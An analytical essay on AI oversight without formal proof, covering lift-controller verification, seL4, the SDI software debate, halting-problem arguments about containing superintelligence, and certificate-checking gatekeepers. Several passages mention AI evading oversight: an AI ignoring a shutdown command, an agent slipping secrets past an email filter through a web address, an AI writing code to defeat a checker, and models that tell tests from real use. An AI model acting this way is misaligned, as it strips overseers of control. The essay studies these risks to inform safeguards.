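# Designing AI oversight when systems cannot be formally verified

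## What formal verification promises, and what is argued from its absence

Formal verification means proving, in a form that a machine can check, that a computer system meets a written specification under stated assumptions. Chip makers and large software firms use it for components whose failure would be very expensive. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among its users. Unlike testing, a proof covers every possible input, including those that nobody thought to try.

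No one has such a proof for a large AI system of the kind that now writes software and answers medical questions. Several writers on AI safety argue that if mathematical proof cannot establish beforehand whether a system is safe, people must monitor it, answer for it and be able to withdraw it. The strength of that argument depends a good deal on what a proof about a program would show.

### A proof about a lift

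Lifts are a standard classroom example. Artale, in *An Elevator Controller*, describes one for a building with four floors. It has a cabin with an engine, a door, a call button on each floor, and a controller, which is a page or two of code. The controller reads the position and direction of the cabin, the state of the door and the buttons, and sends commands to the engine and the door. The rule that matters most is that the cabin must never move with its door open. The NuSMV group, named after the checking program that the exercise uses, writes the rule as a formula:

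AG (door.status = open → cabin.direction = standing)

The letters AG mean "in every state the lift can reach", and the rest means "if the door is open, the cabin is standing still".

An engineer could test this by pressing buttons in various orders, but there are infinitely many orders. The lift has at most 768 states, however, counting every combination of four floors, three engine conditions (up, down, standing), two door conditions, sixteen sets of pressed buttons and a one-bit memory of the last direction of travel. A program called a model checker can go through every state the lift can reach and look for one that breaks the rule.

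Artale gives the controller's rules in plain English and leaves the code to the student. The controller sends no move command while the door is open and no door command while the cabin is moving. If someone has called from the current floor and the door is closed, it opens the door; if someone has called from a higher floor, it sends the cabin up. Suppose the cabin is at floor 1 with its door closed, and two people press the buttons for floors 1 and 2 at the same time. A controller that follows the rules word for word sends "open" to the door and "up" to the engine in the same step, and a moment later the cabin is moving with its door open. A model checker would return NO and print this sequence of events, which verifiers call a counterexample.

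We can fix this by adding a condition that the controller sends no move command while a call from the current floor is waiting. The rule can then be proved. It holds at the beginning because the cabin starts at rest. If the door is open and the cabin is at rest, the controller sends no move command, so the cabin stays at rest. If the cabin is moving and the door is closed, the controller sends no door command, so the door stays closed. If the door is closed and the cabin is at rest, the controller may open the door or start the cabin, but never both. So no step leads from a permitted state to a forbidden one, however long the lift runs and whichever buttons people press.

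*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three things that any such proof needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. In the lift example, the system is the controller's code and the property, or specification, is the formula. The environment is modelled as a set of assumptions, such as that the door closes when the controller sends the command. When the environment is more complex than a lift shaft, the assumptions become a world model, a mathematical description of whatever the system acts on.

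A proof is only as good as the match between these parts and reality. The NuSMV group lists seven ways the hardware can fail, including a door stuck open and a cabin stuck moving up, and asks which failures could set the cabin moving with the door open. In such a case the lift is dangerous even if the controller's code is flawless and the proof is valid. The specification can also be too weak, since a lift that never moves satisfies the rule about doors. An assignment in the University of Toronto's *CSC2108F : Automated Verification* therefore also requires that the lift eventually answer every call. Students must check that none of their formulas holds trivially in this way, and must state and defend their assumptions about the environment.

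*seL4* (Heiser, 2026) describes the proof of a small operating-system core of the same name, which now runs in drones and electric cars. The core's developers proved that 8,500 lines of code meet their specification, which rules out crashes and whole classes of security holes. They assume that the start-up code is correct and that the hardware works as documented. If an attacker can make the memory chips misbehave, Heiser writes, "all bets are off". No one can prove that the specification is the right one either, because people's expectations of a system are informal. The developers could narrow this gap by proving specific properties of the specification, such as that it keeps data confidential, but they could not close it.

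### Why a neural network is a harder case

Somebody wrote each rule in the lift controller for a reason, and the proof followed those reasons case by case. A neural network has no hand-written rules. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs score well on examples, and the behaviour is whatever results. Wing compares the product to a complex structure of if-then-else statements that no human would be likely to write. The network is still an exact mathematical object, so one can state theorems about it, but it lacks the structure that keeps proofs short. A formal-methods practitioner writes in *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* that most real code, by contrast, is simple enough for standard proof techniques, although proving what code does is very hard in the extreme case.

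The inputs are also open-ended. "For all button presses" is clear, but Wing asks what the "for all" should range over when the system is a learned model. It should not cover all possible data, since a model that recognises road signs need only work on the sorts of images that roads produce. Someone then has to specify what those images are, including kinds no one has seen yet, and Wing points out that the assumptions used for this may well be the ones used to build the model. Seshia and colleagues raise the same difficulty for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. To be safe, a modeller can allow the surroundings to do almost anything, as verifiers of device drivers do, but the checker will then report so many failures that could never happen on a real street that its reports become useless.

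Safety can also be hard to define formally. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for the part of a car that tells humans from other objects. They suggest specifying the whole car's behavior instead, by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. This works where harm depends on distance, but it is much less clear what the corresponding formula would be for a system that gives legal advice or runs a company's computers. Wing notes that computer scientists have several reasonable definitions of fairness, some of them incompatible, and that properties such as transparency or ethical conduct may never have a formal definition.

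### From missing proofs to institutions

The argument that starts from these difficulties has four steps.

1. Nobody can prove that an advanced AI system is safe.
2. Testing cannot give the same confidence as a proof.
3. So every release leaves a doubt that nobody can remove beforehand.
4. Institutions that can watch the system, hold people to account and undo a release should manage that doubt.

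Few authors set out all four, and support for them comes from different sources. On the legal side, *Position* (2026), a paper on the assurances that AI laws now call for, says that rules such as Article 55 of the EU's AI Act are beginning to demand proof of properties that current verification practice cannot establish. On testing, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the usual point that evaluations can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Likewise, a thousand uneventful trips in the lift would not have ruled out the case of the two buttons.

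Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, goes from impossibility to oversight within one short paper. Haider defines complete control as the ability to predict everything an AI does and to make sure that it keeps to safety requirements in every possible scenario. The claim concerns artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, above all systems that improve themselves, and Haider gives five reasons why complete control of them is out of reach:

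- Some orders contradict themselves ("Disobey this order"), so explicit commands cannot govern everything.
- Moral rules resist complete codification.
- An AI pursuing a goal may have reason to ignore a command to shut down.
- A consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness, so a machine that designs a more powerful successor cannot prove the successor reliable.
- Deciding whether an arbitrarily complex program will ever harm people is at least as hard as the halting problem, the question whether a given program ever stops, which no single procedure can answer for every program.

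Haider concludes that researchers should stop pursuing perfect containment, accept a small error rate, and put computing power, time and money into detecting and correcting departures from expected behaviour. Haider proposes monitoring the running system, having human reviewers who can intervene, and keeping formal verification as an imperfect aid. Haider also calls on researchers, policymakers and industry leaders to act together, but does not say what power each should hold, and does not discuss liability or how to undo a release. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) addresses the last of these. It starts from the milder premise that for opaque models in changing surroundings "universal correctness is not a realistic design target", then discusses limits on what a system may do, which actions are irreversible, and which human institutions keep a real power to interrupt.

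Haider supports the point about verification by quoting Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, as saying that a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour is by definition one nobody can verify. Klein said this in a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group. His next sentence, which Haider leaves out, nearly summarises the case for institutions: "You'd have to deal with them more like you deal with people". Nobody can prove that an employee or a surgeon will behave well, and societies rely on supervision, the courts and the power to dismiss. But the quotation supports a narrower claim than Haider's, because Klein had said earlier in the interview that systems which do their own reasoning could still be made safe, provided that one can show the reasoning to be sound and can explore what follows from it in the situations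 one expects.

### Four readings of "cannot be verified"

The argument is hard to assess partly because its opening premise can mean at least four things: that no general method exists, that verification is too expensive, that today's tools are inadequate, or that nobody can write the specification. Each of these can be true or false independently of the others, and they support different policies.

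Haider appeals to the halting problem, which rules out any single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. Since this result is a theorem, better technology will not change it. It still allows proofs about some particular programs, such as the lift controller, which a student can verify for homework. A regulator who accepted only this argument would give up on a universal safety checker, but could still require each developer to deliver a proof with the system and reject designs that lack one.

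The original seL4 proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, and Heiser reports that the effort of verification grows with the square of the size of the specification. The prospects look worse for neural networks. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* describes a 2024 attempt by Gross and colleagues to prove things about toy networks, in which the work required rose almost with the cube of the network's width. It calls proofs about the learned component itself a "nonstarter". If the obstacle is the amount of work, it makes sense to concentrate proof on the parts of a system where failure would do the most harm. Klein gives the example of an autonomous aircraft with two controllers. A complex one flies the aircraft, and a simple one, which engineers can check thoroughly, takes over and lands it when something goes wrong. Public funding of verification would be another natural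 response.

Claims about what today's tools can do may soon be outdated. In 2014 Klein thought it unlikely that anyone would carry out a verification like seL4's on software not designed for it, though he allowed that this might change in five to ten years. In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped notice for years. Keles reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code for the project. The proofs cover ordinary software and establish security properties rather than full correctness, so they do not show that anyone could do the same for Claude itself. Someone whose argument rests on the limits of today's tools should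 want provisional rules with a review date and money for research on proof, though a stricter reader might want no releases until the tools arrive.

As proofs become easier to produce, the lack of a specification becomes more conspicuous. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that sells verification, reports that as AI takes over the work of proving, the bottleneck has moved to deciding what to prove and about which model of the program. One of its examples is a deliberately false algebra statement: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. An AI tool that translates mathematics into formal language declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable, with no error for the proof checker to detect.

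That error is easy to spot once someone points it out, but an error in a formal definition of "harmless" might not be. If Haider is right that moral rules resist codification, every such definition will contain errors, and better proving tools will not fix them. Developers could limit AI to tasks that can be adequately specified, but that would exclude much of what people now use it for. Otherwise, an institution has to decide what counts as harm case by case, often after the event, and it will need the information and authority to do so.

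## Earlier disputes over software that could not be proved correct

Computer scientists were arguing about software that could not be proved correct decades before anyone built a large AI model. In 1985, one such argument concerned missile defense. President Reagan had asked scientists in 1983 to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and the Pentagon responded with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for satellites, sensors and weapons that would shoot down Soviet missiles in flight under the direction of an enormous computer program. The office in charge recruited nine scientists, at $1,000 a day, to advise on the computing. One of them, David Parnas, attended the first meeting, thought the matter over and resigned. He told the New York Times that the worst part was that "we wouldn't trust the system" even if the engineers managed to build it (Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits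 Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*).

### A missile shield that nobody could test

Parnas had helped write the software for a Navy bomber and had no objection to weapons research. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) made a purely technical case in eight short essays. First, the programmers would not know in advance what the software would have to identify. Software that distinguishes warheads from decoys depends on assumptions about both, and the attacker would choose how they looked and could change their appearance on the day of the attack.

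No one could test the finished system under realistic conditions either. In Parnas's experience, even a minor change to an aircraft's software required ground tests and then flight tests that approximated battle, and bugs still appeared in combat. An attack might last only half an hour, leaving people almost no time to intervene and none to repair the program. Other military software became reliable because programmers repaired it in the field. Helicopters carried programmers to Navy ships, and Parnas mentions trucks from the Vietnam war with debugging notes still on their walls. He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

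John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that Parnas and his allies were exaggerating what their expertise could show because they disliked the project. In a draft *Statement on SDI* (1985), he wrote that no principle of computer science rules out 10 million or 100 million lines of correct code, and he pointed to AT&T's telephone switching software, which had close to 50 million lines and worked. He went further a month later in *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (1985), written for an online forum on computer failures. He thought people could write and verify the programs if the physics allowed a good defence, though it would be quite difficult.

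McCarthy was right that no theorem ruled the system out, and Parnas had not offered one. Parnas had written that he could not build the system himself, even with all the resources he wanted. That is expert testimony, and it leaves open that someone else might succeed. His reasons do support the conclusion that nobody would have good grounds for trusting the system before it was needed. McCarthy partly conceded this in passing when he wrote that even if SDI worked very well, perhaps no one could be sure of it. His telephone example also supports Parnas's case more than his own. People use telephone exchanges every day, so engineers see the faults and fix them, and a dropped call does little harm, whereas the missile shield's first real use would have been in the war.

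The Pentagon's answer was to test the software against simulated attacks. Commander James Offutt of the SDI office told Mohr that current programming methods would probably not be reliable enough, but that computers could provide realistic tests by simulating attacks. The office set up a National Test Bed for this in 1988, according to *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* (Adams, 1990). Simulation would surely have caught many bugs. But a simulated attack contains only the decoys and tactics that its designers thought of, and nobody knew what the enemy would try.

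At a public debate at MIT, Chuck Seitz, who had stayed on the panel, argued that a hierarchical design made of separate modules would make reliable software feasible. Bowyer (2002), who built a course for engineering students around the debate, sums it up in *"Star Wars" Revisited* as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it", though he admits that this simplifies the debate. Bowyer thinks Parnas's technical argument survived.

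A more serious objection is that the trust the shield needed depended on its purpose. Adams reports that Parnas took Reagan's aim literally, while Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel, would have counted any progress towards missile defence as a major accomplishment. A country that means to give up its other deterrents has to know that the shield works, but one that only wants an attacker to hesitate may get some value from a shield of doubtful quality. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, defended a later system on these grounds in 2001. Parnas's argument is a strong one against relying on the shield, but a much weaker one against building one.

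### Whether a proof would have helped

Parnas wrote a separate essay on the idea of proving the software correct. The programs whose proofs he had seen were well under 500 lines and did neat mathematical tasks. The practical proof techniques dealt with programs that do one thing at a time, whereas SDI software would have run on many computers at once. Some of those computers would have been under attack, and in twenty years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer when hardware failed, and that attempt made extremely unrealistic assumptions. Worst of all, nobody had a specification to prove the software against, and any that someone wrote might be wrong or incomplete.

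He added that proofs are unreliable when they are long, complex and unread by anyone but their author. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) had based an attack on the whole field of verification on this point in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a proof gradually, as its author explains it to colleagues at a blackboard, referees read it, and others rework, generalise and use it. This process exposes errors, though sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In a later case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists reached contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's mistake. The Japanese group conceded only when a third group produced a proof that supported the American result.

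Program proofs get no such attention, because they run to dozens of pages even for a small program and contain no interesting ideas. Nobody would "run into a friend's office" with one, so people must either believe them blindly or not believe them at all. Real programs also change constantly, and a proof about one version may not hold for the next.

De Millo and colleagues thought that blind belief would be dangerous as well as unjustified. The designers of Euclid, a programming language for verified programs, had made no special provision for run-time errors, reasoning that verified programs should not have any. De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic effect: the more firmly designers believe that a system cannot fail, the worse the failure when it comes. They preferred the attitude of engineers, who cannot deduce that a bridge will stand and never mean "perfect" when they say "reliable".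 Engineers learn what to trust by building things and watching how they perform. Advocates of AI oversight now recommend something similar, but this approach would have been little use to Parnas because it requires failures that people can survive and learn from.

Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification* that verification could not, even in theory, completely guarantee how a program would perform, however many people checked the proof. Fetzer reasoned that one can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical cause of physical events, and logic alone cannot guarantee what a physical machine will do. Ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989) replied in an indignant letter, *Editorial Process Verification*. They protested that Fetzer had misrepresented their goals, which had never included an absolute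 guarantee.

McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, drafted an answer to both critiques that is more useful than either side's polemics. He listed what can still go wrong after a proof:

- The machine may break down.
- The manual may describe the machine incorrectly.
- The compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, may have a bug.
- The program that checks the proof may have a bug.
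- The specification may not describe what the customer wanted.

McCarthy then imagined a program that controls landings at an airport. One specification might cover only what the program tells the pilots, for instance that it clears an airplane to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this is a purely mathematical question. Another specification is that the airplanes land safely, which also depends on the sensors, the radio, the pilots' obedience and the absence of other aircraft. Proving this would require a world model, a mathematical theory of how pilots and airplanes behave, and the conclusion would hold only as far as the theory did. McCarthy did not find this peculiar, because the same is true of all applied mathematics. Fetzer's objection therefore limits what a proof can establish, but proofs are still useful.

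### What later systems settled

Several of the doubts from this period turned out to reflect the limits of the tools of the time. The seL4 operating-system core is far larger than any verified program Parnas had seen. CompCert, a C compiler, has been proved to produce machine code that behaves as the source program requires, which largely deals with the third item on McCarthy's list. In *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses*, Recto (2020) takes these two systems to show that De Millo and colleagues were too pessimistic, but thinks De Millo's group rightly doubted that success with toy programs would simply carry over to real ones.

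Concurrency, the running of many processes at once, has also become less of an obstacle. The proof of seL4 depended on the system having no concurrency. *Security proofs prove non-failproof*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, describes how the makers of CertiKOS, a later system, verified fine-grained concurrency with far fewer years of work.

In a programme called HACMS, DARPA, the US military's research agency, put the verified seL4 software on an unmanned helicopter and had a team of professional hackers attack it. The hackers started with control of one part of the helicopter's software and could not break out of it. This is good evidence that the proofs made the software more secure. SDI could not have had a trial like this, in which the attackers were free to choose their tactics and would have harmed nobody by succeeding.

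The claim that fully automatic verification was "out of the question" has aged worst. De Millo and colleagues cited an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take about two thousand pages. Cook roughly estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people would have needed 132,800 hours to put a recent 166-page mathematics paper by OpenAI into machine-checkable form. OpenAI verified the proof in 17 hours using the proof assistant Lean.

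No one has to read such a proof, because a small program checks every step. That program may have bugs, which is McCarthy's fourth item, but Lean (2026) now hosts several independently written checkers, and a disagreement between two of them reveals errors that neither would catch alone. In a way this is the social process that De Millo and colleagues thought impossible, with scrutiny applied to the checkers rather than to individual proofs.

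Their worry about misplaced confidence has held up better. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects people to stop looking at AI-written code once it comes with a proof, just as they no longer look at compiler output. This is reasonable if the specification covers everything that matters. One of Lean's examples comes close to that, with a theorem that compressing and then decompressing data returns it unchanged. But when a program's purpose is vaguer, people who stop reading its code lose a chance to notice what the specification left out.

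Faulty hardware and faulty specifications therefore remain, and SDI would have suffered badly from both. Ladkin recounts an argument by the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith that computer systems rest on models of the world and that every model has to ignore something. Smith's example was the moon mistaken for a missile, which *Can Programs Be Verified?* (Rapaport, 2012) mentions in a bibliography of the debate. If the designers of a warning system forget about the moon, a proof that the program meets their specification will not reveal the omission.

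### When oversight can stand in for proof

Parnas started from the same premise as Haider but concluded that scientists had a duty to tell the President they could not deliver the missile shield. He did not ask for a body to supervise it. The only outside review he called for was of how the Pentagon chose its research projects.

Yet Parnas knew very well that nearly all useful software lacks a proof. He called programming a trial and error craft, in which managers release a program once the discovery of new errors has slowed to a rate they can accept. Users then find more errors and programmers correct them. He accepted this for ordinary software and rejected it for SDI because the things that make it work would have been missing. If we turn his objections round, we get three conditions under which oversight can stand in for proof:

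1. People can test the system in the conditions it will really face, and learn from its failures, before anything they cannot afford to lose depends on it.
2. While the system is running, someone can notice that it is going wrong and intervene in time.
3. After a failure, someone can repair or withdraw the system before the damage becomes irreparable.

A system need not meet all three conditions equally well. Nobody can repair a parachute during a jump, but its makers can drop it a thousand times beforehand. The launch of a space shuttle was hard to rehearse in full, but as Parnas pointed out in the MIT debate, NASA could call it off up to the last second, whereas a president could not postpone a war. Testing is a poor substitute for the other two conditions when there is an adversary, who can study the tests and then do something else. SDI met none of the three conditions, so its overseers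 would have had no way to intervene.

Whether institutions should manage the risk of an AI system that nobody can prove safe therefore depends on how the system is used. A chatbot that drafts letters meets the conditions fairly well, since its users see the drafts before sending them and the developer can replace the model. An AI system that answers cyberattacks within seconds may leave people no time to intervene. A model that can tell a test from real use undermines the first condition, much as an enemy with unknown decoys does. When all three conditions fail, the lack of a proof is a reason not to rely on the system at all.

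However, the comparison with SDI is too pessimistic in one respect. The Soviet Union would have chosen the time and scale of the attack, but an AI developer chooses how fast to release a system, how many people can use it and what it may do without permission. A regulator can therefore make the three conditions a requirement for release.

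## What computability theory rules out

Parnas never claimed that a theorem ruled out the missile shield, but Haider does make that kind of claim about AI. The theorem goes back to 1936, when Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. His proof is short and undisputed, but people disagree about what it implies for AI.

### From the halting problem to a test for harm

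Suppose we had a checker, H, that takes the code of any program and an input for it, and always correctly returns "stops" or "runs forever". We could then write a program, G, that takes the code of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own code as input. G then loops forever if H returns "stops", and stops if H returns "runs forever".

When G runs on its own code, it runs forever if H returns "stops" and stops if H returns "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when, as here, no single procedure answers it correctly in every case.

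Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. If a program never stops, waiting will not reveal this, and no other method reveals it in every case.

Given any program T, we can build a new program that first runs T, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T stops. We could therefore use a checker that recognised every harmful program to determine whether T stops. Since T could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

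The same argument applies to behavior other than harm. If the last step is "return the square of the input" instead, it shows that nobody can build a perfect detector of programs that compute squares. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published the general result that every question about what programs do is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs. This result does not cover questions about a program's text. A checker can easily determine whether the code contains an instruction to delete files, but it cannot determine in every case whether the program will ever reach it.

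### Whether anyone could contain a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) applied this construction to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2021. They describe a superintelligence as a program that takes the state of the world as input and acts on the world. To contain it, a control procedure must block the program whenever it would harm people and let it run otherwise. That requires a harm checker, and no harm checker works for all programs and inputs. They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program and could take harmful actions, and conclude that containment is impossible. The Max Planck Society announced the result under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

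The result from Alfonseca and colleagues depends largely on their definition of containment, which requires the control procedure to let the program run in every harmless case. A cautious procedure that also blocks some harmless actions does not count, although most people would accept one. In their 2021 abstract, they claim only that "total containment" is impossible. They also argue that a harm checker would have to simulate the program it judges, which is not true in general. The proof about the lift, for example, covers infinitely many sequences of button presses without running any of them.

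Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied within weeks in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They pointed out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers want to know about particular programs. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers can also write code that is easy to verify. According to CSER, writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

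This reply is right about what the theorem covers, but a particular program can still be very hard to judge. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program of a few lines that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody had proved the conjecture when Pérez-Acle wrote, though no counterexample exists below 4 × 10^18.

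One fixed program can also raise an undecidable question if it runs other programs. If an AI system executes whatever code it receives and can do harm afterwards, no procedure can tell, for every piece of code, whether the system will do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore need to assume that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. That reply was easier to defend in 2021 than it is now, when AI agents routinely write and run code.

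Engineers can leave the system free to run any code and put the harmful action out of its reach. A computer with no network connection can run any program, but none of them will send an email. The argument for undecidability applies only if an arbitrary computation can trigger the harmful action. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) overlooks this when it infers from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that powerful enough models "will exhibit irreducible and unpredictable behavior". Some of their behaviour may be unpredictable, but they still can't send email without a network connection.

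*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) proposes using this separation to govern AI agents. The agent's code may compute anything but can only request actions, such as sending a specific email, and a gate checks each request against a list of permissions. Rice's theorem does not apply to the gate, because the gate inspects a request and does not have to predict what a program will do.

This works well for rules about which tools an agent may use. It is less helpful in McCann's own example, where an agent evades a filter on outgoing email by hiding sensitive data in a web address and then visiting it. The gate will certainly receive the request, but it still has to detect the secret in the address. McCann concedes that a gate will faithfully enforce a bad policy.

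### Systems that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding the halting problem by building only systems that are certain to stop. An ordinary neural network qualifies because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then finishes. If the input is L bits long, one could in principle try all 2^L possible inputs and check each output with a "judge function", a program that returns true if the output is acceptable.

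Melo and colleagues acknowledge that checking every possible prompt is infeasible in practice. A prompt of 100 characters, at eight bits each, has about 10^240 possible versions, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Other ways of verifying a network need less computation, but the amount they need also rises steeply with the network's size.

It is also easy to lose the guarantee that a system will stop. A chatbot generates text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which it might never do, so developers set a maximum length. An agent puts the chatbot inside a second loop, in which it acts, reads the result and acts again, and this loop needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues suggest either a step counter or a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any possible reward. The counter is safer because a penalty guarantees stopping only if the system actually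 maximises the reward its designers wrote down, which is one of the things they want to verify.

Melo and colleagues write that if it is decidable whether a system stops, other properties of the system are decidable too, including alignment. This holds if the inputs have a maximum length, but Pérez-Acle gives a counterexample for inputs of unlimited length. A program receives a number n, runs some other program for n steps, and outputs 1 if the other program has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. It always finishes, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 would require solving the halting problem. The counterexample does not rule out the proposal for real AI systems, which have limits on both time and input, but both limits are necessary.

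Stopping also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a program can do harm before it stops. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this. They also make a more practical suggestion: run the judge on every output and replace any output it rejects with a harmless default. This removes the need to check all the inputs beforehand, but the method depends on the judge, and someone still has to write the specification.

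### What a gatekeeper can confirm

Pérez-Acle gives the most detailed account of what the theorems leave possible. In it, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads the code and decides whether each one may run. The gatekeeper must back every approval and refusal with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. For example, "this program opens the safe at step 412" is a certificate, since anyone can run the program for 412 steps and look.

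A program must follow three rules. It must never open the safe. It must not reveal a secret, so the report it publishes has to be the same whichever of two secret memos it received. And it must eventually answer every request.

| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret | No | No |
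| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, for the first T steps only | Yes | Yes, but checking can take about T steps |

A "No" in the table means that every sound method misses some cases. Many individual programs still have a certificate of compliance. For example, a program whose code contains no instruction for opening the safe will never open it.

The first row follows from an asymmetry in the halting problem. If a program opens the safe, running it long enough will show this. But a program might search for the solution to a puzzle and open the safe only when it finds one. Showing that this program will never open the safe requires showing that the puzzle has no solution, and no method can do this for every unsolvable puzzle.

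Leaks of secrets can also be hard to detect. If one report has a 0 where the other has a 1, the program has leaked. But suppose the program publishes a 0 immediately if it receives the first memo, and if it receives the second, it works on a puzzle and publishes a 0 only after solving it. If the puzzle has a solution, the two reports will eventually match. If not, the second report stays empty forever, which reveals which memo the program received. An observer who has waited a year cannot distinguish the two cases. The rule about requests has similar problems. An answer to one customer is no evidence that the next will get one, and an observer can't tell a customer who will never get an answer from one who faces a long wait.

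Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm compliance with a rule about visible behaviour exactly when a finite record of events can permanently establish that compliance. The practical advice is to write requirements in that form where possible. "Publish a signed statement before acting" is such a requirement, because once the program has done this, nothing it does later can undo it. However, the requirement covers less, because a program may publish its statement, act as promised, and then do something else without violating it.

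A gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program will always fail to approve some safe one, however many rules it has. For any such gatekeeper, one can write a program that searches for the gatekeeper's certificate that the program is safe, and does something unsafe only if it finds one. The gatekeeper can never approve this program, because approval would make it unsafe. The search therefore never ends, and the program is harmless but never approved. The program is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's own code. Approving it as a special case creates a new gatekeeper, for which someone can write another such program.

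When there is a time limit, such as an hour, one can find out whether a program opens the safe within it by running the program for that long in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do no damage. Pérez-Acle proves that no method that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. The proof uses a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted, so any verdict the gatekeeper gives well before the deadline is wrong. Pérez-Acle built a program of this kind against each of eight gatekeepers. The gatekeeper that simulated the program for the whole allotted time was right about the one built against it at every time limit, and the other seven were always wrong about theirs.

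Rehearsing a single run in full only doubles the computing required, but there are two further problems. First, a rehearsal needs the same inputs as the real run, and an agent that reads websites and talks to customers gets inputs that nobody can replay in advance. Second, without a time limit, the only bound on a program's behaviour is the size of the machine. The lift had at most 768 states, but a machine with m bits of memory has 2^m, so 300 bits are enough for more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Every question about a real computer is decidable in principle, but this is of little practical use when there are too many states to check.

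### How often programs defeat a test

The programs in these proofs are contrived, so the proofs don't show how often the problem occurs in other programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and tested them by running each for a fixed number of steps. About 1.6% were unsafe. A test of 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs at the shortest length but 30.2% at the longest. A test of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs in total, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

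Longer tests did not help in the same way with secrets. However long the test, it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. In the longest tests, the wrongly rejected programs each published the same endless report for both secrets but at different speeds, so one report was always longer than the other when the test ended.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones, because random programs rarely delay their violations, while a program written to defeat the gatekeeper always succeeds. I fully accept the claim about adversarial programs but am more cautious about the one about random programs. The error rates exclude programs whose status Pérez-Acle could not settle, and these are the most likely to commit late violations. Random strings of up to 24 instructions are also unlike real software,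 which routinely delays actions for innocent reasons. For example, a program that deletes old files after thirty days will pass any week-long test, even if it deletes the wrong files.

For AI, it matters who writes the program. CSER could find it reassuring that an unpredictable program takes effort to write, because human engineers have no reason to make that effort. An AI system that writes code might have a reason if it gains something from getting the code past a checker. The simulations do not show how often this happens, and Pérez-Acle does not claim that they do.

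### Approving only what one can check

A gatekeeper does not have to sort every program correctly. It can use a conservative approval list, a checkable set of programs that contains nothing forbidden and leaves out some programs that are safe. Pérez-Acle states the condition for success in terms of three sets:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

P is the set of permitted programs, O is the set the gatekeeper must approve, and A is the set it does approve. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do its job exactly when some set A that contains all of O and nothing outside P has a membership test that always finishes with the right answer. No such set exists if O contains every safe program, but one does if O contains only programs of a simple, recognisable form.

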